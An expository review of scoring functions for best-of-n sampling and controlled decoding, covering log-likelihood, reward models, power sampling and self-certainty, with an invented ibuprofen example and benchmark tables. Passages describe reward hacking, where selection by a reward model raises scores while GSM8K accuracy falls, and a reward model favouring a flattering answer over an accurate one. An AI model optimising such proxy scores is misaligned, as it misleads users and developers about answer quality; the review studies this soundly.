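# Scoring functions for choosing among candidates in best-of-n sampling and controlled decoding

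## How candidates are drawn, scored and selected

Best-of-n sampling and controlled decoding both use scores to steer a language model's output. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n complete responses to one prompt, computes a numerical score for each, and returns the response with the highest score. Controlled decoding scores single tokens (the words and word fragments in which a model writes) or short blocks of them while the response is still unfinished. The scoring function, which produces these scores, may be, for example, the model's own probability for the text, the output of a separately trained reward model, or another language model's grade. Neither method changes the model's weights, so any difference from its ordinary output comes from the scores and how the program uses them.

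Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, cite work from 2020 and 2021 as the influential early uses of best-of-n. Best-of-n has since spread well beyond chat. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe parallel sampling as one of the two main ways to spend extra computation on an answer, along with letting the model write more. Writing more also depends on parallel sampling, because the reinforcement learning that teaches models to use long reasoning estimates its rewards from parallel samples.

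### Tokens, responses and the reference model

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use a toy vocabulary of three tokens with the numbers 3, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Dividing the numbers by a temperature before applying softmax changes the spread of the probabilities. At temperature 0.5 the top token's probability rises to 88%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 55%. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

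The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The product of many token probabilities shrinks fast, so people add their logarithms instead. The sum is the total log-likelihood, and dividing it by the number of tokens gives the mean. A total of −20 corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion, which is normal for a sentence or two of ordinary prose.

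The reference model is the frozen model p from which the candidates are drawn. It may have been trained further after pre-training. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) takes it to be a model already fine-tuned on example answers, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) also allows for one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Access to the model varies too. Huang and colleagues assume access to the log-probability of every sampled response, while *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers commercial interfaces that return text and no probabilities. Best-of-n still works through such an interface with an outside score, but not with a score computed from the reference model's own likelihood.

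### An invented example

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, and the program draws four candidates. The responses and numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Tokens | Total log-likelihood | Mean log-likelihood | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "ask your doctor" | 5 | −4 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| B: fluent, wrong reassurance | 40 | −20 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
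| C: accurate, with the right warning | 60 | −48 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| D: long and flattering | 150 | −165 | −1.1 | 1.7 |

C is the best answer, but none of the three scores selects it. Total log-likelihood selects A, whose probability is a product of only five factors. Mean log-likelihood removes that advantage and selects B, whose tokens are the most predictable on average. The reward model, trained on people's preferences between responses, ranks C above A and B but scores D 0.3 higher than C. Each selection takes the highest-scoring candidate from the same set, so the results differ only because of the scoring function.

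### Whole responses, blocks and single tokens

Best-of-n on complete responses needs only samples from the reference model. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) put practical values of n between 4 and 128, and note that matching the best post-training methods may take values from 1,000 to 60,000. If the hardware can generate all the responses in parallel, waiting time hardly grows with n, but the number of processors needed does.

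A good answer must also be sampled before any score can select it, a limit that *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats as fundamental to sampling methods. If 5% of the reference model's responses are as good as C, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 19% with 4 candidates, 56% with 16, and 96% with 64. Increasing n does not help if the model never produces such a response.

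Selection can happen block by block instead. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) draw K continuations of M tokens each and keep the one rated highest by a prefix scorer, a model that estimates how an unfinished response will turn out. They repeat this until the response ends. The user can start reading after the first M tokens are selected, whereas best-of-n shows nothing until every candidate is finished. The method also matched the reward of whole-response selection with up to ten times fewer candidates.

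Coin flips illustrate where that saving comes from. Suppose a sequence of ten fair flips is scored by its share of heads. Drawing two whole sequences and keeping the better one gives about 59% heads on average, while drawing two flips at each position and keeping the better one gives 75% for the same twenty flips. Heads and tails average out within a long sequence, so the scores of whole sequences vary less than those of their parts, and choosing between them gains less. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) develops this argument for rewards that add up over independent symbols, but acknowledges that neither assumption holds for language. A promising opening can lead to a poor answer, so the saving depends on how well the prefix scorer predicts the quality of the full answer.

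Keeping a single block at each step is also risky, because all later blocks build on it even if it was a poor choice. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) describes a less risky variant that keeps several unfinished responses, scores extensions of each and drops the lowest-scoring ones. The paper adds a way to vary the number kept from block to block, so that more of the computing budget can go to the blocks that matter most.

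The finest-grained method changes the probability of each next token before the program draws it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual rule, which takes the reference model's log-probability for a token, adds a weight times the score of the text with that token appended, and applies softmax. In the three-token example, suppose a prefix scorer estimates final rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three continuations, and the weight is 1. The sums are 3, 3 and 2, and the probabilities become 42%, 42% and 16%, so the third token is no longer nearly excluded. No token is ruled out, and the reference model's probabilities, which reflect fluency, still affect every draw. The method needs those probabilities and scores for many possible continuations at each position.

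### The objective behind the procedures

All three procedures have the same trade-off in view. A higher expected reward is good, but a steered model that moves too far from the reference model may lose abilities that the reward does not measure. The standard measure of movement is the KL divergence. For a steered distribution π,

KL(π‖p) = the average, over responses drawn from π, of log[π(y|x) / p(y|x)].

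It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that are rare under p. The objective subtracts it from the expected reward, with a positive number λ setting the price of movement:

maximise E_π[r(x,y)] − λ · KL(π‖p).

The solution has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line. Substituting the definition of π* into the objective turns it into λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. People call π* the tilted distribution, because it is the reference distribution with its weight leaned towards high rewards. A large λ leaves it close to p. As λ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward responses that p can produce. (Many papers write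 β for 1/λ.)

Nobody can sample from π* directly because computing Z(x) requires a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are around 10²⁸² responses of 60 tokens alone. Next-token reweighting avoids this sum by summing only over the vocabulary at each step. Mudgal and colleagues proved that it exactly solves a token-by-token version of the objective if the prefix scorer is exact. They acknowledge that this version is more restrictive than the whole-response objective.

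### Soft best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n has no λ in it, so the only way to ask for more or less steering is to change n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* supplies the missing control. The program draws n candidates and scores them as before, but then picks one at random, choosing candidate i with probability

exp(rᵢ/λ) / [exp(r₁/λ) + … + exp(rₙ/λ)].

The formula omits the reference probability p because the candidates are drawn from p, so responses that are probable under p already appear more often among them. The rule becomes ordinary best-of-n as λ approaches zero. As λ grows, it approaches a uniform choice among the candidates, which is equivalent to drawing a single response from the reference model.

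With the four ibuprofen answers and the reward-model scores, λ = 5 gives A, B, C and D chances of 18%, 24%, 28% and 30%. At λ = 1 the chances are 3%, 16%, 35% and 47%. At λ = 0.25 the flattering answer D is chosen 76% of the time. Raising the temperature makes the reward model's mistake less frequent, but C is never more likely than D, and its chance peaks at about 35%. High temperatures also make the dangerous answer B more likely.

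As the number of candidates n grows, the output distribution of soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper bounds this divergence by sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With n = 16, the bound is 0.017 at λ = 1, so the two distributions are very close. At λ = 0.1 it is 344, which is too large to be informative. Stronger steering (smaller λ) therefore needs many more candidates for the bound to guarantee a close match.

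Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, proved that soft best-of-n, for any n, never moves further from the reference model than the tilted distribution with the same λ does. With λ fixed, extra candidates bring the output distribution closer to this tilted target. The size of the drift from the reference model depends on which outputs have high rewards. In a test with eight possible outputs, rewarding rare outputs moved the distribution substantially more than rewarding common ones.

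### How far best-of-n moves the output

Ordinary best-of-n selects a response using only the rank order of the candidates' scores. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that it returns a response y, assuming no two distinct responses have the same score. Let F be the probability that a random response from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n candidates do, which has probability Fⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n score strictly lower gives the probability of returning y, Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

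The same reasoning shows that selection quickly concentrates on the highest-scoring responses as n grows. The top-scoring 1% of the reference model's responses make up 15% of the output at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64, whether or not they deserve their high scores.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is at most log n − (n−1)/n, using natural logarithms. This bound is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. To derive the formula, treat the rank F as a continuous quantity between 0 and 1, so that the best of n draws has density n·Fⁿ⁻¹, and average the logarithm of that density. For years, papers gave the result as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, because real responses can repeat. If a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the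 formula grows without limit.

The bound is tight when every response is so improbable that n draws almost never contain a duplicate, as with long open-ended answers. It is loose for prompts with one obvious reply. When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answered "What is the capital of France?", with its own log-likelihood as the score, the formula was already quite inaccurate at around n = 20. Published curves that plot reward against this formula therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.

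When selection is done block by block, the bound on divergence is added once for each block. With K = 4 candidates per block, a 60-token answer in three blocks of 20 tokens has a total bound of 1.9, three times that of a single choice among four whole responses. Some of the blockwise method's efficiency comes from steering more per candidate, so a fair comparison has to hold both the divergence and the number of samples equal.

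Whether best-of-n also uses its divergence efficiently depends on the measure of success. Beirami and colleagues measured the win rate, which is how often the selected response outscores a fresh one from the reference model. It can be at most n/(n+1), or 80% for n = 4, and in their small examples best-of-n came very close to the highest win rate possible for its divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* measured the size of the reward instead. In its example, three outputs have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, and the rarest has nearly all the reward. Best-of-n stayed clearly short of the optimum there until n reached about 50, because it uses only the ranking of the responses and ignores how much better the top one is.

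### The score, the true reward and the selection rule

The r in these formulas can stand for either the score that the program computes or the true reward, which is the quality people want, such as a correct proof, code that passes its tests, or safe advice about ibuprofen. In Huang and colleagues' framework, the true reward exists, but the program never observes it and has to rely on an imperfect reward model. Every guarantee about reaching the tilted distribution concerns whichever r is in the formula. With the reward-model scores from the ibuprofen example, even a perfect sampler would favour a flattering answer over an equally probable accurate one.

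Schweisthal and colleagues measured the gap between score and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with checkable answers. They stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 test problems, using three reference models, and selected among the responses with an open reward model. As n grew, the score of the selected response kept rising, but accuracy rose and then fell. This pattern is known as reward hacking, and a developer who watched only the score would have missed it.

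On GSM8K, the true reward is a definite number. Sriraman and Block doubt that this holds for open-ended writing, where the evidence is people or strong models choosing between two responses. Raters can agree that C beats D even when there is no fact about whether the margin is 0.3 or 3. Sriraman and Block therefore judge a method by its true win rate, and a reward model by how often it misorders a pair of typical responses. This suits best-of-n, which uses only the order of the rewards, but it is a problem for the KL-regularised objective, because exp(r/λ) depends on the size of the differences between rewards.

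The selection rule is a separate choice from the score, and the same score can have different effects under different rules. Doubling every reward-model score in the ibuprofen example doesn't change which candidate best-of-n selects, nor does any other transformation that preserves the order. Under soft best-of-n at λ = 1, the same doubling raises D's chance from 47% to 60%, the same effect as halving the temperature. Next-token reweighting is also sensitive to the scale of the score. A temperature or weight reported in a paper is therefore hard to interpret without that scale, and two scoring functions compared at "λ = 1" may steer the output by very different amounts.

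## The reference model's own log-likelihood as the score

The log-likelihood that the reference model assigns to a candidate is the score that takes the least compute. The model already computes each token's probability during generation, so scoring only requires adding the log-probabilities. It needs no second model, labelled data or answer key. As before, the total is the sum over a response's tokens, and the mean is that sum divided by the number of tokens, |y|.

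A program can draw its candidates at a low temperature and still score them with the original probabilities, and most of the experiments below do so.

### How length changes the ranking

No token has a probability above 1, so each extra token lowers the total log-likelihood or leaves it unchanged. At an average of −0.5 per token, another 20-token sentence lowers the total by 10, which makes the response about 22,000 times less probable. In the ibuprofen example, "ask your doctor" has a total of −4 and the accurate 60-token answer has −48, although both average −0.8 per token.

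Drawing more candidates makes this worse. A reply with a total log-likelihood of −4 has a probability of about 1.8%, so it appears among 16 candidates 26% of the time and among 64 candidates 69% of the time, and it almost certainly wins whenever it appears.

Dividing by length removes the advantage of short responses, but it rewards padding. Suppose the fluent, wrong answer B (40 tokens, mean −0.5) repeated itself for another 40 tokens, which score −0.05 each because repetition is easy to predict. Its total would fall from −20 to −22, but its mean would rise from −0.5 to −0.275. Mean log-likelihood can therefore favour long outputs, including some that never reach an answer, as the experiments on confidence scores in the next section show.

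### The power distribution

Log-likelihood can also serve as the reward r in the KL-regularised objective. Putting r = log p into the formula for the tilted distribution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(log p(y|x)/λ) = p(y|x)^(1 + 1/λ),

where ∝ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". With α = 1 + 1/λ, this is p to the power α, or the power distribution. At α = 1 it is the reference model. At α = 4, the value in most experiments, λ is 1/3, and a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows without limit, all the probability moves to the single most probable response. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this identity to connect sampling methods with reinforcement learning in which a model's own log-likelihood is the reward.

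Using mean log-likelihood instead changes the exponent to 1 + 1/(λ|y|), which depends on response length. At λ = 1/3, the exponent is 1.6 for a 5-token response and 1.05 for a 60-token one, so mean log-likelihood hardly sharpens the distribution over long responses.

Finding a model's most likely response is hard, even though the likelihood of any given response is easy to compute. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) shows that the search is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. Best-of-n with total log-likelihood is a crude form of this search.

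### Why low temperature is something else

Sampling at temperature 1/α is a different operation, though people often confuse the two because it also raises probabilities to the power α. The difference appears even in two-token responses, as in this example adapted from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025). Suppose a model starts with "a" 40% of the time and "b" 60%. After "a" it always writes "b", and after "b" it writes either token with equal probability.

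| Response | Reference model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 40% | 31% | 47% |
| ba | 30% | 35% | 26% |
| bb | 30% | 35% | 26% |

The most probable response is "ab". Low temperature makes it less common because it sharpens the distribution over the first token without accounting for the second, and "b" is the more probable first token. The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, so it makes "ab" more common.

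*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that low-temperature sampling generally differs from the power distribution because it rescales the probabilities to sum to one at every step, by a different constant for each unfinished text, while the power distribution uses one constant for all responses. According to a theorem in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the power distribution's next-token weight is the low-temperature weight multiplied by the sum of the α-th powers of the probabilities of all continuations after that token. In the example, this sum is 1 after "a" and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after "b".

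*PreSTO* (2026) points out a drawback of this preference for openings with a few very likely continuations. If "ba" and "bb" were two ways of writing the same correct answer, the reference model would give that answer 60% of the time. The power distribution at α = 4 would give it only 39% of the time, because it favours the single most likely text over an answer that can be written in many ways.

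### What likelihood can and cannot tell apart

A likely response resembles what the model usually writes after such a prompt. Its grammar is normal, it stays on the subject, and it follows a common line of argument. On questions the model mostly gets right, a likely response is also more often correct.

The model p both generates and scores the candidates, so the score adds no preferences beyond those already in the model. If the model's training text mostly reassures people about ibuprofen, a wrong reassurance will have a high likelihood, and drawing more candidates will not reveal the error. Huang and colleagues attribute any improvement to computation. The model's most likely response may be correct but have a probability of one in a million, so ordinary sampling will almost never produce it. Searching for likely text can then find it without adding any knowledge.

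Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, worked out exactly when that search helps. Let P(α) be the probability that a response drawn from the power distribution is correct. Differentiating it with respect to α gives

dP/dα = Cov(correctness, log p) = P(1 − P) · (average log p of correct responses − average log p of wrong ones),

with the covariance and the averages taken under the power distribution at that α. More sharpening helps when correct responses are the more likely ones and hurts when they are not. The sign can change along the way. At very large α only two responses matter, the most likely correct one and the most likely wrong one. Correct answers may be more likely on average while the single most likely response is a short evasion, and then sharpening helps at first and later does harm.

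Researchers working on text generation found mismatches between likelihood and quality well before the current interest in reasoning. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard et al., 2022) describes some of the fixes, such as a minimum length for translations and nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens to avoid dull or degenerate text. The paper also reports that likelihood predicted quality well when a model extracted facts from text much like its training data. In translation, the correlation between an output's likelihood and its quality was −0.52 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and −0.56 with beam search, which keeps several likely partial outputs and so searches harder for likely text. A 530-billion-parameter model answering questions about sports showed correlations of only 0.07 to 0.11,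 depending on the prompt.

### Sharpening with best-of-n

Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" to mean any process that shifts a model towards responses to which it gives high scores. They tested the simplest version on seven models and six tasks in mathematics, logic and science. They drew 50 candidates at temperature 1, kept the one with the highest total log-likelihood, and compared it with greedy decoding.

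Best-of-n beat a single ordinary sample for every model and task. The results against greedy decoding were mixed, though every model gained on at least one task and every task had at least one model that gained. Correct responses tended to have higher log-likelihoods than wrong ones across all models and tasks. The improvement usually levelled off at 10 to 20 candidates.

In some cases accuracy fell as n grew. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was too weak at some of the tasks for its likelihoods to be informative. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on grade-school mathematics, the length effect gave the highest totals to short responses that skipped the reasoning. Mean log-likelihood and a majority vote among the answers both generally gave larger gains than total log-likelihood.

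The 50 candidates almost always included a correct answer, so a better score could have improved accuracy much more. On true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, 50 varied guesses would nearly guarantee a correct answer, but guessing is less likely to explain the result on the mathematics problems, which had numerical answers.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du aimed at the power distribution itself, using a standard statistical procedure called Metropolis–Hastings. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens and then tries ten times to improve the text so far. Each time it picks a random position, keeps everything before it, and has the model rewrite the rest at temperature 0.25. It accepts the new text with probability

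min{1, [p(new)^α · q(old|new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new|old)]},

where q is the probability of proposing one text when starting from the other. It then adds the next block and repeats, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens. The constant that nobody can compute appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels. With enough rewrites, the output provably follows the power distribution. On competition mathematics the procedure generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

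The results attracted attention because power sampling came close to reinforcement learning without further training. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model scored 49.6% with plain sampling and 74.8% with power sampling. After reinforcement learning on problems of the same kind, it scored 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, power sampling raised Phi-3.5-mini's score from 21.3% to 73.2%.

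Sampling at temperature 0.25, without power sampling, achieves a large part of these gains. It raised the Qwen model to 69.0% on MATH500, which accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained, and Phi-3.5-mini to 58.5% on HumanEval, which accounts for 37.2 of the 51.9 points.

*Power-SMC* (2026) speeds up the method by generating many responses in parallel. Each response has a weight, which is its probability under the model raised to the power α, divided by the probability with which the sampler generated it. When the weights become too uneven, the sampler drops low-weight responses and copies high-weight ones. The paper proves that, among sampling rules that do not look ahead, sampling at temperature 1/α is the only one that removes random variation in the weights within a single step. At that temperature, a response gets a higher weight if the model's next-token predictions were consistently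 concentrated on a few tokens.

### How much of the gain is temperature

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) compare these methods with plain best-of-n in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They sampled the best-of-n candidates at temperature 0.25. They also tested a variant that generates 16 responses in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. They used MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

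| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, MATH500 | GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Best-of-n, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-n, mean | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-n with copying | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
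| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |

For the base model on MATH500, lowering the temperature adds 24.1 points. Choosing among the low-temperature candidates by mean log-likelihood adds another 4.1 points, while choosing by total log-likelihood subtracts 0.5. Comparing best-of-n by mean log-likelihood with plain sampling would therefore show a gain of 28.2 points, of which selection contributed about a seventh. The instruction-tuned version of the same model starts at 73.1%, and no method in the table raises it by more than 3.9 points.

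The GPQA columns, where random guessing scores 25%, show little effect. Best-of-n by mean beats Power-SMC for all three models, but by at most 0.7 points, which is too small to mean much when each of the 198 questions is worth half a point. The variant with copying does nearly as well as Power-SMC on MATH500, but on GPQA it scores below a single low-temperature sample for all three models.

Talwar and colleagues also argue that the power samplers never reach the power distribution. In their run of Power-SMC with 64 parallel responses, the weights soon became so uneven that only about 8 responses still counted, and the final 64 shared 6 distinct beginnings. On the problem they plotted, changing α from 1.5 to 4 barely changed the likelihood of the output. This is because the log-likelihoods differ by tens of units, so multiplying the differences by 1.5 or by 4 leads to the same choice. If log-likelihoods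 span 20 units, then at α = 4 the bound for soft best-of-n described earlier, which limits the divergence from the target, stays above 1 until n reaches about 3 × 10²⁵.

On this account, the samplers search for likely text, and best-of-n is a simpler search of the same kind. The MATH500 results only partly support this, because Power-SMC is still ahead of best-of-n by mean, by 3.4 points for the Qwen base model and 2.8 for Phi. Only the variant with copying closes most of the gap.

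### Temperature and selection as substitutes

How much of the improvement is credited to temperature and how much to selection depends on which is counted first. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) defend power sampling in *Reasoning with Sampling*, which shares its short title with Karan and Du's paper. They used mean log-likelihood to select from both ordinary and low-temperature candidates, and allowed best-of-n about as many tokens as their power sampler had used on the same question. AIME26 consists of 30 olympiad-level problems from 2026.

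| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | HumanEval | AIME26 | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | HumanEval | AIME26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 48.6 | 32.2 | 4.2 | 57.4 | 47.4 | 4.5 |
| One low-temperature sample | 69.5 | 56.5 | 6.2 | 77.6 | 72.3 | 6.2 |
| Best-of-n, ordinary | 75.7 | 49.1 | 10.4 | 78.2 | 68.4 | 9.7 |
| Best-of-n, low-temperature | 74.4 | 61.0 | 4.1 | 74.4 | 74.7 | 3.1 |
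| Zhou and colleagues' power sampler | 78.8 | 58.9 | 13.3 | 80.1 | 77.8 | 9.9 |

With ordinary candidates, selection alone adds 27.1 points on MATH500 for the first model and 20.8 for the second. With low-temperature candidates, it adds 4.9 points for the first and lowers the second's score by 3.2. Lowering the temperature and selecting by likelihood both move the output towards text that the model rates as probable, so there is little to gain from adding one to the other. Talwar and colleagues' figures therefore show that selection adds little once the temperature is low, which doesn't mean that log-likelihood is a useless score.

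Selecting from low-temperature candidates also hurt both models on AIME26, the hardest test. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that maximizing likelihood is a poor goal, as Karan and Du had warned.

The power sampler in the last row changes where Karan and Du's method starts its rewrites. Rewrites from random positions mostly start in the middle of a calculation and alter small details. Zhou and colleagues start them where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. The solution could more often take another course at these points. In a blind check on MATH500, a language model classified 19.6% of them as real decisions, compared with 5.6% of random starting points.

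With matched compute, the power sampler beats the better of the two best-of-n versions by 0.2 to 3.1 points in five of the six columns and loses by 2.1 points in the other. This comparison somewhat favors best-of-n, since nobody knows in advance which version will do better. Even so, the power sampler's advantage over a simple selection rule is small.

### Collapse to very short outputs

If existing samplers fail to sample from the power distribution, a method that succeeds might perform better. Talwar and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the model with a reward proportional to log p, which makes the power distribution the exact optimum of training. They raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4.

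The results differed sharply between models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best scores of any method tested. Phi-3.5-mini reached 43.6% on MATH500, slightly below best-of-n. The Qwen base model produced outputs too short to be useful, and the paper reports no score for it.

The ibuprofen example shows why this happens. "Ask your doctor" has a probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. Suppose the remaining 98% is spread over 60-token answers with a probability of e⁻⁴⁸ each, so there are about e⁴⁸ of them. Raising each probability to the fourth power gives the short reply a weight of e⁻¹⁶ and each long answer a weight of e⁻¹⁹². The long answers then have a total weight of only e⁻¹⁴⁴. Their number no longer makes up for their low individual probabilities, so the power distribution produces the short reply practically every time.

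Best-of-n and the approximate samplers avoid the most extreme cases of this because they search only a limited number of texts. On MATH500, the outputs of Karan and Du's sampler were slightly longer than the base model's, at 679 tokens against 600. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning protects a model by teaching it a normal length for answers.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) had more success with training towards the power distribution. Using sixteen candidates raised the untrained model's accuracy by 12.4 points, and the trained model achieved 11.6 points of that gain with a single response. Closely matching this distribution does not have to lead to collapse, but the outcome evidently depends on the training method and the starting model.

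### Adapting the amount of sharpening

Xiao and colleagues' formula implies that the best α differs from question to question, and they checked this on 20 MATH500 problems. Accuracy was highest at α = 16 on one problem and already perfect at α = 2 on another. Using α = 4 for every problem gave accuracy that was on average 17 percentage points lower than using the best tested value for each. Picking the best of five measured accuracies exaggerates this gap a little, but the variation is large.

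The best α depends on which responses are correct, which the program cannot determine. Xiao and colleagues use agreement among responses instead. Their method raises α if responses that share an answer with many others also have higher log-likelihoods, and lowers it otherwise. It scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with Karan and Du's 74.8% for power sampling with α = 4. Part of that gain probably comes from voting, because the method returns the most common answer among its samples, whereas Karan and Du's figure is for single responses.

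Voting and sharpening can also interfere with each other. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) studies cases where power sampling fails when a program combines several responses, and changes the target distribution to preserve the variety that combining them requires.

Harder problems have produced weaker results. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's sampler to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the sampler scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 and below greedy decoding at 11.1%. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, against 13.3% for greedy decoding. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is so predictable that even the total log-likelihood hardly penalises it.

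Models already trained with reinforcement learning may also gain little from power sampling. Xiao and colleagues tested one such model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which scored 49.2% on MATH500 with plain sampling and 49.4% with power sampling at α = 4. Low-temperature sampling reduced its score to 41.2%. The published gains come mostly from open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about much larger models.

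### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and science questions with checkable answers. There are few tests of helpfulness and even fewer of harmlessness.

Karan and Du ran the main recent test of helpfulness, using the 805 everyday requests in AlpacaEval 2.0. A language model judges how often a response beats one from GPT-4-turbo, with a correction for length. Power sampling raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 7.1% to 8.6%, while low temperature lowered it to 5.3%. Phi-3.5-mini scored 14.8% with plain sampling, 17.7% with power sampling and 18.2% with low temperature. The effects were small and inconsistent, and the test did not include best-of-n by log-likelihood.

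The nearest evidence on harmlessness is Josifoski and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 and prompts that can lead to toxic text. The correlation between an output's likelihood and its non-toxicity was between −0.10 and 0.10 for every decoding method. Among the five best candidates for a prompt, the more likely ones were somewhat less toxic when the model was producing high-likelihood text. This did not help much because the model assigned most of its probability to toxic continuations.

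## Confidence and agreement among candidates as scores

Log-likelihood uses only the probability of the sampled token at each position. Confidence scores use the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary to measure how concentrated the model's predictions were while it wrote a response. Agreement scores measure how much a response has in common with the other candidates. Like log-likelihood, neither needs a trained evaluator or an answer key.

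### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a confidence score called self-certainty. At each position, it takes the KL divergence between a uniform distribution, which gives all V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, and the model's next-token distribution. The score is the average over all |y| positions in the response:

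self-certainty(y) = −1/(|y|·V) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log[V · p(j | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)],

where i runs over positions and j over the vocabulary.

The three-token vocabulary from earlier has probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Multiplying each by 3 gives 2.12, 0.78 and 0.11. Their logarithms are 0.75, −0.25 and −2.25, which average −0.58, so the self-certainty at this position is 0.58. If the program draws the 3.5% token, the position contributes −3.35 to the log-likelihood, but its self-certainty is still 0.58.

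| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0 | 1.10 |
| 70.5%, 26%, 3.5% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 50%, 49.9%, 0.1% | 1.67 | 0.70 |

Entropy is a more common measure of uncertainty than self-certainty, and lower entropy means more confidence. With three possible tokens, a near-even split between two of them has high entropy. Yet it gets a higher self-certainty score than a distribution with one token at 90%, because the third token has almost no probability. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of very unlikely tokens are.

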